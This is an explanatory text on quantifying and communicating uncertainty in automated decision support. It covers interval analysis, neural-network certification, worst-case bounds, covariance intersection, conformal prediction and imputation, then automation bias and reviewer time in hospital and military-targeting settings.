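Interval analysis runs a calculation with the lowest and highest values an input could have. Suppose a program multiplies a missing input by 0.2 and adds it to the rest of a score, and the input must lie between 1 and 4. The input can then change the score by at most 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.6. If the rest of the score is 1.1, the total lies between 1.3 and 1.9. With a decision threshold of 1.5, the decision depends on the missing input, because any value above 2 takes the total over the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, the total stays below the threshold for every possible value, so the software can decide without the input.

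In the earlier sepsis example, a lactate between 1 and 4 put the patient's risk, corrected for the base rate, between 0.6% and about 6%. The threshold for treatment was 5%, so the decision depends on the lactate result in that case too. A result above about 3.7 would justify treatment.

If several inputs are missing, their effects add up, so checking them one at a time can mislead. Suppose the score is 1.0 without two missing inputs, each of which could raise it by at most 0.6, and the threshold is 1.8. Either input alone can raise the score only to 1.6, but together they can raise it to 2.2, which is above the threshold.

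The same approach works for reference data. Suppose an analyst established a site's use with 99% certainty ten years ago, and all we know about how often such sites change use is that the rate is between 0.5% and 6.4% a year. The chance that the record is still right is between 51% and 94%. Even the top of that range is below a 95% threshold, so the commander needs someone to look at the site rather than a better estimate of the rate.

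If every input lies within its assumed range, the true result is guaranteed to lie within the calculated range. This guarantee usually fails because an input range is too narrow. For example, suppose the range for lactate ends at 4 and lactate has a weight of 0.2. Lactate can be well above 4 in a very ill patient, and a true value of 9 could put the score 1.0 above its calculated maximum. The safest limits are the lowest and highest physically possible values.

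### Certified bounds for neural networks

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes interval bound propagation, a simple way to extend this idea to neural networks. Software calculates a range for each unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and continues to the output. The final range always contains the true range, but it can be far too wide.

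A small example network has one input, x, between 1 and 4. One unit computes max(0, x − 1), another computes max(0, x − 2), and the output is the first minus the second. The units' ranges are 0 to 3 and 0 to 2. The interval method treats the units as if they varied separately, so it gives an output between −2 and 3. The true range is 0 to 1, because the difference rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 1 to 2, then stays at 1 as both units rise together.

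More exact verification programs split the problem into cases according to which units are switched on. Two cases are enough here, one on each side of x = 2. A network with 300 such units could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers eliminate most of them early, but they can still run out of time.

For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change, measured in steps of 1/255 of the full brightness range. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for six networks trained to make such proofs easier, and the table shows four of these networks. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of very small photographs.

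| Images and network | Largest change per pixel | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The results don't show whether the wide or the standard CIFAR-10 network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network looks less robust, but the verifier left more of its cases unresolved. If all the unresolved images were safe, the wide network's figure would be 74.6% and the standard one's 72.6%.

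Even 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness range, and making a network certifiable at that level greatly reduces its accuracy. Melis and colleagues started with networks trained to resist deliberate attacks. One classified 72.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under strong attack at 2/255, yet the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images tested. Their method produced a certifiable version, with 65.1% of images proved correct, but accuracy on unchanged images fell from 88.7% to 79.2%. At 8/255, accuracy on unchanged images fell from 73.6% to 53.7%.

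Another approach adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the image can change that answer, though this certificate holds only with high probability. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy on chest X-rays ranging from 61.9% down to 41.4% at twice the permitted change and a higher noise level.

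Verifiers can handle much larger changes when only a few inputs vary. One set of problems in the competition covers a network with five inputs and 300 units that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Another requires proofs over every possible state of a control system with two to six inputs. A third, from an aerospace company, lets between 2 and 16 sensor readings vary by 5% to 40%. By contrast, the problems about a moving indoor camera involve thousands of pixels and allow shifts of only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

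The competition's text problems cover small classifiers with 128 hidden units, which sort sentences after a language model has converted them to numbers. A proof about such a classifier doesn't extend to the language model.

A certificate covers only the input changes it specifies. Fog can change pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a certificate for small pixel changes doesn't apply to it. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a school as a barracks, a verifier may well prove that small pixel changes won't alter the label.

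The verifier may also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported. The winner gave one such answer and settled 3,164 problems, while an unfinished new entrant gave 955 such answers. Rounding is a particular difficulty because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which real computers don't use.

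### Worst-case bounds for missing outcomes

Missing outcomes make it hard to tell how often a system fails. Suppose a hospital uses a program on 1,000 patients and later learns the outcome for 850 of them. The program failed in 34 of those cases, or 4%. The other 150 could all be successes or all be failures, so

$$0.85 \times 0.04 = 3.4\% \;\le\; \text{true failure rate} \;\le\; 0.85 \times 0.04 + 0.15 = 18.4\%$$

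The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and his *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) gives the general formula. It combines the average for the known cases with the lowest possible value for the missing ones to get the bottom of the range, and with the highest possible value to get the top. For yes-or-no outcomes, the range is as wide as the share of missing cases. If 15% of outcomes are missing, the range spans 15 percentage points, even with a million patients. In a small sample, sampling error adds to this uncertainty.

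Further assumptions narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows it, as in this table.

| Assumption about the 150 unknown cases | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4% to 18.4% |
| They fail at least as often as the known cases | 4.0% to 18.4% |
| They fail at most three times as often as the known cases | 3.4% to 5.2% |
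| Both of the above | 4.0% to 5.2% |
| At least 100 of them fail at the same rate as the known cases | 3.8% to 8.8% |
| All of them fail at the same rate as the known cases | 4.0% |

If the highest acceptable failure rate is 10%, the hospital needs some assumption about the missing outcomes to show that the program meets it. The assumption in the fifth row would be enough. It follows an idea in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024), which caps the share of cases that are missing for reasons related to their outcomes. The last row is the usual assumption that data are "missing at random". Manski points out that nobody can test this assumption with the available data, because the outcomes needed to test it are missing.

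Tracing some of the patients is better than making assumptions about them. If staff find 100 of the 150 and eight of those were failures, the range becomes 4.2% to 9.2% without any assumption about the other 50.

Critics often complain that worst-case ranges are too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys in 1953 and gave them up for that reason. They also don't work for outcomes with no upper limit, such as the cost of treatment. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that exact figures based on poorly supported assumptions are worse, and that researchers produce them because journals and the public reward strong conclusions. If someone needs a single number, the middle of the range, 10.9%, can be wrong by at most 7.5 percentage points, while the 4% figure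 could be wrong by 14.4.

The same method applies to the earlier example of a bank that refused 300 of 1,000 applicants. Of the 700 borrowers, 35 failed to repay, so the default rate for all 1,000 lies between 3.5% and 33.5%. Lee and colleagues warn against treating every refused applicant as a defaulter, which here would mean taking 33.5% as fact. When the person who decided may have seen something that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's behaviour in court, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can only bound the comparison between an algorithm and human decisions.

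These bounds fail if the recorded outcomes are wrong or if some cases were never recorded. The 15%, for example, excludes crashes that nobody reported.

### Combining estimates that may share a source

Fusion software often combines several estimates of the same quantity, such as a vehicle's position. The uncertainty of each is usually given as a variance, the average squared error, so a variance of 100 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 10 metres. If two estimates with a variance of 100 have independent errors, the combined variance P is 50:

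$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = 50$$

Combining two estimates that repeat one source does not reduce the error. *State Estimation* (2026) warns about systems that ignore this and send their estimates back and forth. Suppose two vehicles share one position estimate with a variance of 100 square metres, which is a typical error of 10 metres, and take turns combining their own version with the other's as if they were independent. After ten exchanges, the software reports a typical error of 0.8 metres, although nobody has taken a new measurement.

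Covariance intersection is a safe rule when nobody knows how much two sources overlap. It gives them weights that add up to 1:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega) P_2^{-1}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

With two variances of 100, covariance intersection gives 100 whatever the value of ω. For a single quantity, the combined variance is never lower than the smaller of the two input variances. The method is more useful when the sources have different strengths. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 25 from east to west and 400 from north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 47 in both directions. Assuming independence would give about 24.

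*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends the rule for separate tracking systems, networks with no central computer, and maps that a robot reuses. The result doesn't understate the error, however much the sources overlap. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that this holds only if neither source understates its own error. If a tracker reports a variance of 100 when the true variance is 400, the fused variance can be too small by the same factor. The reported variance must also allow for systematic errors, such as a map that is 50 metres off.

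The drawback of this rule is that its bound can be far above the true error, as in one example in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016). *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) notes that this makes the overlap worth measuring. Engineers who know part of the overlap can use split covariance intersection, a variant of the rule analysed in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025). If two estimates each have a variance of 100, of which 60 might come from a shared source and 40 is certainly independent, the variant gives a combined variance of 80.

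The rule applies to numerical estimates, so it doesn't solve the problem of one informant's story arriving as three reports.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. Suppose a hospital has 999 past patients whom the model didn't learn from, and wants ranges that miss the truth at most 5% of the time. For each patient, it calculates how far the predicted length of stay was from the actual one. It then sorts these errors and takes the one at position

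$$\lceil (999 + 1) \times 0.95 \rceil = 950$$

If the 950th smallest error is three days, every new prediction gets a range of three days either way.

This works because the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 999 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new patient's error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it is among the smallest 950 is 95%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the ranges will then be wide. A 5% target requires at least 19 past cases. The 95% is an average over possible sets of past cases, and the true figure for a particular set of 999 is usually within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

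For a classifier, the method produces a set of labels instead of a range. An analyst who sees a set containing both "barracks" and "school" knows that the image isn't enough to decide between them. The method can also replace a proof when a network is too large to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses it this way and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one.

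An overall figure of 95% can conceal very poor results in a small group. If the ranges contain the truth for only 60% of a group that makes up 5% of cases, and for 96.8% of everyone else, the total is

$$0.05 \times 60\% + 0.95 \times 96.8\% \approx 95\%$$

If that group then grows to 30% of cases, overall coverage falls to about 86%. The developers could calibrate the group separately, but it would contain only about 50 of the 999 past cases, so its range would depend on one or two of the largest errors.

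Prediction ranges from conformal methods are often too narrow for patients with missing tests, because their outcomes are harder to predict. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that, averaged across all patients, the ranges contain the true outcome at the guaranteed rate with almost any method of filling in the missing values. But the rate can be too low for patients with particular combinations of missing values.

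*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the width of the range depend on which values are missing. The method uses decision trees, which can handle missing values directly. One version guarantees the target coverage among patients who lack a chosen measurement, such as lactate. Another guarantees it for each combination of missing measurements that appears in the calibration data, but the guarantee is only approximate for other combinations.

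They tested the approximate version on predictions of how long intensive-care patients would stay, using 300 inputs, 1,000 calibration cases and a coverage target of 90%. The 2,331 test patients had 50 different combinations of missing values. A comparison method that filled in the gaps covered 89% of patients overall but fell short of the target for 27 of the 50 combinations. That count is weak evidence because the combinations averaged fewer than 50 patients each, so about half would fall below 90% by chance. The average shortfall, which is stronger evidence, was 4.9 percentage points for the comparison method and under 0.5 for the new one, with ranges of about the same width. The remaining failures were mostly in combinations that were rare in the calibration data.

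Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. If developers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, but this doesn't help with a kind of case that has never occurred before. Fan and colleagues note that such reweighting is only as good as the estimate of the change. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proposes a method for missing values that doesn't require exchangeability, and it relates the loss of coverage to how much the groups of cases differ.

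### Filling in missing values

Filling in a missing value with a single number, a form of imputation, can be dangerous even if the number is a good average. Suppose a sepsis patient's missing lactate is equally likely to be 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 5. The average is 2.5, which gives a risk of 2.0%. But the risks for the five values are 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.4%, 3.0% and 13.1%, which average 3.8%. Using the average lactate gives about half the correct risk because risk rises steeply at high lactate values.

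Multiple imputation keeps all five values. Analysts make several copies of the data, fill the gaps in each with different plausible values, and run the calculation on each copy. If the doctor has to decide at once, 3.8% is the figure to compare with the 5% threshold. But one of the five values would put the patient well over the threshold, so the blood test is probably worth waiting for.

The statistician Donald Rubin developed multiple imputation for large public datasets. The method produces several copies of a dataset, each with different plausible values in place of the missing ones. Its main advantage over filling each gap with a single value is that the differences between the copies reveal some of the uncertainty. The people who build a dataset can also do the imputation themselves, often knowing more about its gaps than later users do, and those users can still work with standard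 software.

Manski argues that the method has no special merit if the model behind the imputed values is wrong. In the hospital example, suppose the 150 unknown cases failed 12% of the time, but analysts imputed them at the known rate of 4%. The true overall rate would be 5.2%, but the estimate would stay close to 4% however many copies the analysts made. The copies would also agree closely, which could make the wrong answer look reliable. Manski quotes a US Census Bureau document on a housing survey, in which the bureau admits that it doesn't know how close its imputed values are to the real ones.

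Analysts can reduce this danger with a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the assumption and see when the decision changes. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, the program in the hospital example exceeds that limit when more than 10.7% of the unknown cases are failures, about 2.7 times the rate among the known cases. Someone who knows why the outcomes are missing can judge whether a rate that high is plausible. It is quite likely if patients stopped attending because they were getting worse, but unlikely if a computer fault erased a week of records. The analysis can still be falsely reassuring if nobody tries a pessimistic enough assumption.

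Replacing a missing input with a single value does no harm when interval analysis shows that every possible value leads to the same decision. Otherwise, doing so is most dangerous when the input is missing for a reason connected with the outcome, or when later users can't tell that the value is a substitute.

### Choosing a method

| What is uncertain | Method to try | What someone has to vouch for |
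|---|---|---|
| A few missing inputs to a simple score | Interval analysis | The range of each input |
| Small changes to an image or to sensor readings | Certified bounds | That the permitted changes include those that will occur |
| The failure rate when some outcomes are missing | Worst-case bounds | The number of missing cases, and the accuracy of the rest |
| Several numerical estimates that may share a source | Covariance intersection | That no source understates its own error |
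| The error of the next prediction, with plenty of past cases | Conformal prediction | That the new case is like the past ones |
| Many missing inputs in a dataset | Multiple imputation with a sensitivity analysis | The reasons why values are missing |

If the calculated range lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, the analyst can stop there. If the threshold is inside the range, it is better to look for more data before adding assumptions. Any added assumption should have a reason that doesn't depend on the answer it produces, because an analyst who tries enough assumptions will eventually find one that permits the strike. If the threshold is still inside the range when time runs out, the information isn't sufficient, and the fallback that the designers or commanders chose in advance applies.

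Several methods may apply to one case. A hospital could use interval analysis for a patient's missing lactate and worst-case bounds for the program's failure rate. An uncertainty wrapper may be more suitable for errors that depend on measurable conditions such as rain.

### Uncertainty that nobody modelled

The main objection to formal bounds is that they cover only the uncertainty someone thought to include. A range for lactate doesn't account for a blood sample labeled with the wrong patient's name. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that there are probably many possible explanations people can't conceive of because nothing in their experience resembles them. A precise bound could do harm if a commander reads "certified" or "95%" and stops looking for other problems.

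The objection is strong when a bound supports taking a dangerous action, but much weaker when the bound shows that the information is insufficient. Adding a source of uncertainty normally widens a range, so if the known uncertainty already leaves the decision open, unknown sources are unlikely to settle it. A commander can therefore treat a finding of insufficient information as fairly firm, and a finding of sufficient information as dependent on a list of assumptions. A single score without a bound has the same unknown sources of error and does not show the known ones.

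Later outcomes can show that something is missing from the model. Ranges with 95% coverage should miss the true value in about 10 of 200 new cases. If they miss it in 24, at least one assumption is almost certainly wrong, even if nobody yet knows which. A hospital can run this check within weeks, because it learns by then how long its patients stayed.

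## Presenting uncertainty to the person who decides

A calculated range helps a commander or a doctor only if they can understand it, often within a few minutes and while doing other work. One screen can show what they need: the judgement, its probability, the age and independence of the decisive evidence, what is missing, and what would change the judgement.

In the earlier example of the disused textile factory, the file holds the bread driver's report of soldiers (June 3), two copies of it, a satellite image of army trucks and a drone crew's sighting (June 5). Only the driver's guess suggests that no civilians remain. Suppose it is now the morning of June 9, analysts put the chance that soldiers still use the wing at 90%, and the commander requires 95%. A poor message would be:

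> Textile factory: enemy barracks. Very likely, high confidence. Five sources. No civilians reported. Approve strike?

Each phrase has some basis in the file, but the message misleads. The five sources amount to three observations, and none has a date. "No civilians reported" could mean that somebody searched the site or that nobody did. The message also runs likelihood and confidence together, which US intelligence standards discourage. A better version would be:

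> There is not enough information for a strike. Soldiers are very likely using the east wing (90%, range 80% to 95%), but the required probability is 95%, and nobody has checked for civilians elsewhere on the site. A drone crew last saw soldiers on June 5, four days ago. A delivery driver independently saw them on June 3, and two other reports repeat the driver's account. A drone flight over the whole site could change this assessment and would take about two hours, but checking for civilians indoors would require another source.

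This summary takes about half a minute to read. Civilians have a separate line because even complete certainty about the soldiers would not settle whether civilians are present. The source grades, images and calculations can go on a second screen, but the age of the evidence and the gaps in it must stay on the first because a busy reader may never open the second.

### Words and numbers

The US intelligence community's Directive 203 defines "very likely" as a probability of 80% to 95%. A commander who needs to be 95% sure that a building is military could therefore read that it is "very likely" military when there is a one-in-five chance that it is civilian.

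Many readers don't know the official scale or don't use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could click a link to the official scale, some could hover over the phrase to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets after the phrase. On average, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 66% with brackets and 32% with words alone. The link and the hover text helped much less than the brackets. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the hover text.

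The 66% partly reflects a strict measure. Someone who read "very unlikely (5–20%)" as 10% to 15% would score only 33%, despite staying inside the official range. But everyone was scored the same way, so the advantage of giving ranges in brackets is convincing. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a later experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's scale, in which numerical ranges also worked better than words alone, whether or not the words appeared beside them.

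The order of the number and the word also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research on four ways to express a 20% chance. When "unlikely" stood alone or came first, people tended to pick outcomes at the extreme end of the range or beyond it. With "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers were spread fairly evenly around the right one. A range shouldn't replace a best estimate. In Mandel, Tran and colleagues' *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, people calculated more accurately with exact probabilities than with words, but ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 gave no advantage over words. The better message therefore gives 90% first, then the word and the range.

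The words used to describe a probability can also imply a recommendation. "It is unlikely that children are inside" and "there is a small chance that children are inside" could both describe a 10% risk, but the first encourages a strike and the second discourages it. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the recommendation.

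Intelligence agencies have often avoided numerical probabilities for fear that the numbers would make weak judgements look rigorous. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested how such numbers affect decisions, using 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public. People who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, the opposite of what critics of using numbers had feared.

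Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found in *Words or Numbers?* that participants were more cautious about a gamble when its odds were given in words. This seems to be the opposite of the result for the security professionals, who were more cautious about an operation when given numbers. The study gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that might pay 200 pence and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. For a 75% chance, worth 150 pence on average, people who saw the number asked for 154 pence and those who saw "likely" asked for 140. The gap remained among people who understood "likely" as about 75%.

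The lottery result deserves less weight. Only 51 people saw the numbers, and both groups wanted about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning and an expected value of 2 pence, so many may not have understood the pricing task. A private bet is also a poor model of a decision to attack. Still, the results conflict, which is a reason not to choose a format just because it seems to make people cautious. Numbers are preferable because readers agree more closely about what they mean.

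Who supplies the number also matters. In the 2017 experiments, people who had to estimate probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially the weaker estimators. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time.

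Those were quick survey answers, and finished analysis can be much better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that were, if anything, underconfident. Still, a commander who feels 90% sure after glancing at a file shouldn't replace a tested estimate with that feeling.

### Automation bias and displays of confidence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, even when available evidence contradicts it. People can act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no warning. The second error is easy to overlook, since a screen without a warning looks the same whether the checks passed or never ran. A good display therefore lists the checks that ran.

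People also trust systems too little, a mistake called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

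The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore encourage more reliance than none. The 16% figure is uncertain, though, because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

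Switching isn't always a mistake, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The participants got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance.

A newer experiment comes closer to measuring the error. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

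This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The army selects its cadets, and they took the test three years after the public did. The cadets were also students looking at pictures, so the result may not apply to officers approving strikes.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably far too high, because the number of trials they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. That total would include rounds in which people were already right, received correct advice and had nothing to change.

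Both experiments also tested a simple display of confidence. Participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials with the first description and 4.6% with the second, while the young public sample hardly reacted. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the reassuring label nearly doubled the cadets' switching without making the advice any better. Because it is sensible to pay attention to a test record, a display should show such a label only if someone can produce the supporting test results from similar conditions.

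Neither experiment tested a percentage that changes with each detection. Chatbots add another problem because they mostly express uncertainty in words, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) also worry that a system that converses in ordinary language encourages officers to treat it like a human companion and use it for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

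Better software may not eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review showing that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If 98% of a detector's findings are right, a reviewer approves an average of 49 correct findings before seeing a wrong one, and may by then be approving them out of habit.

### Alert fatigue and warnings that stop the process

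One response is to add warnings, but people who see too many false or trivial ones stop reading them. This is alert fatigue, a familiar problem in hospitals.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 target files rely on an outdated record. A sensitive check flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 current files, so fewer than one warning in six is real. If reviewers get used to false warnings and dismiss four in five warnings unread, they will read only about 4 of the 18 outdated files flagged. A stricter check might flag just 14 outdated files and 10 current ones. If reviewers read all 24 warnings, they will catch 14 outdated files, so the stricter check protects more people even though it flags fewer of these files. The reading rates are invented, but designers can measure the real ones.

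Some warnings only provide information, such as "Lactate missing" beside a sepsis score, which lets the nurse see the gap and continue treatment. Other warnings stop the process until someone responds. For example, a targeting program could block a file from being sent for approval until a named person enters the date and source of a new check on the building.

As with other fallbacks, whether the system should stop the decision or only show a warning depends on whether waiting is safe. A missing form shouldn't block a sick patient's treatment, but it can usually hold up a strike on a building. If no reviewer responds, the strike should stay on hold. An "OK" button isn't enough to release it, because a reviewer can press the button without checking anything, and the stop then works only as a warning.

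Stops also take staff time. If 50 of the 1,000 files trigger one and each takes half an hour to resolve, that is 25 hours of work. Stops are best kept for a few conditions, such as a record past its review date, a match with a no-strike list, or a type of building that civilians normally use.

### Whether speed leaves time to verify

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that it gives people more time to think. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that the Maven system now handles work that used to be spread over eight or nine systems (ABC 17 News). An officer who no longer copies coordinates between programs could spend that time looking at a recent image. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads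 Central Command, says that humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot (Democracy Now!).

Critics reply that a final decision means little without time to examine the evidence. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an essay on an international law blog, describes workflows with thousands of outputs that people must judge in seconds. It argues that states should test the software, staff and pace together, because a model that does well alone may do badly under those conditions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that these systems reshape people's judgement by choosing and ranking what people see. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics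 warn* (2026).

Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong.

Some arithmetic helps to show what is possible. If 20 reviewers share 1,000 items over 24 hours, each item gets

$$\frac{20 \times 24 \times 60}{1{,}000} = 28.8 \text{ minutes}$$

This assumes that one person reviews each item and that every reviewer works around the clock. With two 12-hour shifts, ten reviewers are on duty at a time and the average falls to 14.4 minutes per item. If each of them spends two hours of the shift on meals, briefings and handovers, it falls to 12 minutes. If two people also review every item, each has an average of 6 minutes per item.

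The volume is realistic. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity (2026). After the first day, strikes averaged about 300 targets a day, which would give the same 20 reviewers 40 minutes per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before, so the strike count doesn't show how fast anyone reviewed them.

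Both sides can be right, as an example with the same team shows. The team has 12,000 working minutes a day. Suppose assembling the file for each target takes 60 minutes and verifying it takes 20, so the team can handle 150 targets a day. Software then cuts the assembly time to 5 minutes.

| Targets per day | Minutes to assemble each file | Minutes left to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| 150, without the software | 60 | 20 |
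| 150, with the software | 5 | 75 |
| 480, with the software | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000, with the software | 5 | 7 |

The software makes all the options in the table's lower three rows possible, and commanders choose among them when they set the number of targets. The critics' worry seems well founded, since militaries mostly promote these systems for acting faster than the enemy. The best evidence would be how long reviewers spend on each target and how many they reject, but armed forces rarely publish either figure. A commander who wants to protect verification can first set a minimum review time per target and let that limit the number of strikes.

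Time pressure probably also makes people rely more on the software. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

Training has the most direct support. In an experiment within Friedman's study, two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. The training is so short that every force should try it, although better survey scores don't show that the effect lasts for months or holds under the stress of an operation. The cadets' results are consistent with the idea that longer education about AI also helps, but can't prove it. Putting numbers beside probability words also has good experimental support.

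CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to decide in advance when and where staff may use a decision-support system. It also recommends exams for operators involved in lethal operations, regular recertification of units, an officer responsible for AI in each unit, and records of errors and harm. These proposals are sensible, but they come from CSET's analysis of the risks, not from trials comparing units with and without them.

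None of the experiments on automated advice tested a second reviewer, but many European breast-screening programmes have long had two radiologists read each scan. The benefit depends on whether the reviewers work independently and how much time they have for each file. If one reviewer misses 20% of bad files, two independent reviewers together miss 4%. If the second sees that the first approved a file, and so repeats half of the first's misses, together they miss at least 10%. If halving the time per file raises each reviewer's miss rate to 45%, two independent reviewers together miss about 20%, which is no better than one reviewer with twice the time per file.

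These experiments also did not test giving people the authority to stop a strike. This authority could help because a junior analyst may be the only person who has noticed that an image is old. But it does little good if using it harms the analyst's career or if a superior can cancel the stop without answering the analyst's concern.

A force can test both measures on its own staff by planting files with known faults in exercises. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 40%, and the true rate is probably between 19% and 64%. Even at 64%, about one faulty file in three would get through. The force could then repeat the exercise with a second reviewer, fewer files or a different screen, and keep whichever changes raise the catch rate.

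## Recording what was known at the time of the decision

The screen that a doctor or commander relied on may show something different a day after the decision, because new results arrive and people correct old entries. A decision record preserves what people knew, didn't know and assumed when they chose, so reviewers can judge the choice fairly and, if it went wrong, look for the input that caused the error.

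### What goes in the record

In this invented case, a man arrives at an emergency department at 2 pm. The sepsis program from the earlier examples estimates his risk before his lactate result is back, and a doctor has to choose between starting antibiotics and waiting for the result.

| Field | What it should contain | Entry at 2:30 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Question and threshold | The options, and the certainty that policy already required | Start antibiotics now, or wait for the lactate result? Hospital policy is to treat at a risk of 5% or more |
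| Inputs used | Each value, its source and its age | Pulse, temperature and blood pressure from the bedside monitor at 2:20 pm; medication list from the family doctor, last checked 11 months ago |
| Inputs sought but unavailable | What people asked for, when, and why they don't have it | Lactate: sample sent at 2:10 pm, result due by 3:15 pm |
| Model and data versions | The exact software, settings and reference data | Sepsis model 3.2; base rate of 2%, from 2025 admissions |
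| Output with uncertainty | The estimate on the screen and its range | 3.8%, or between 0.6% and 13.1% depending on lactate |
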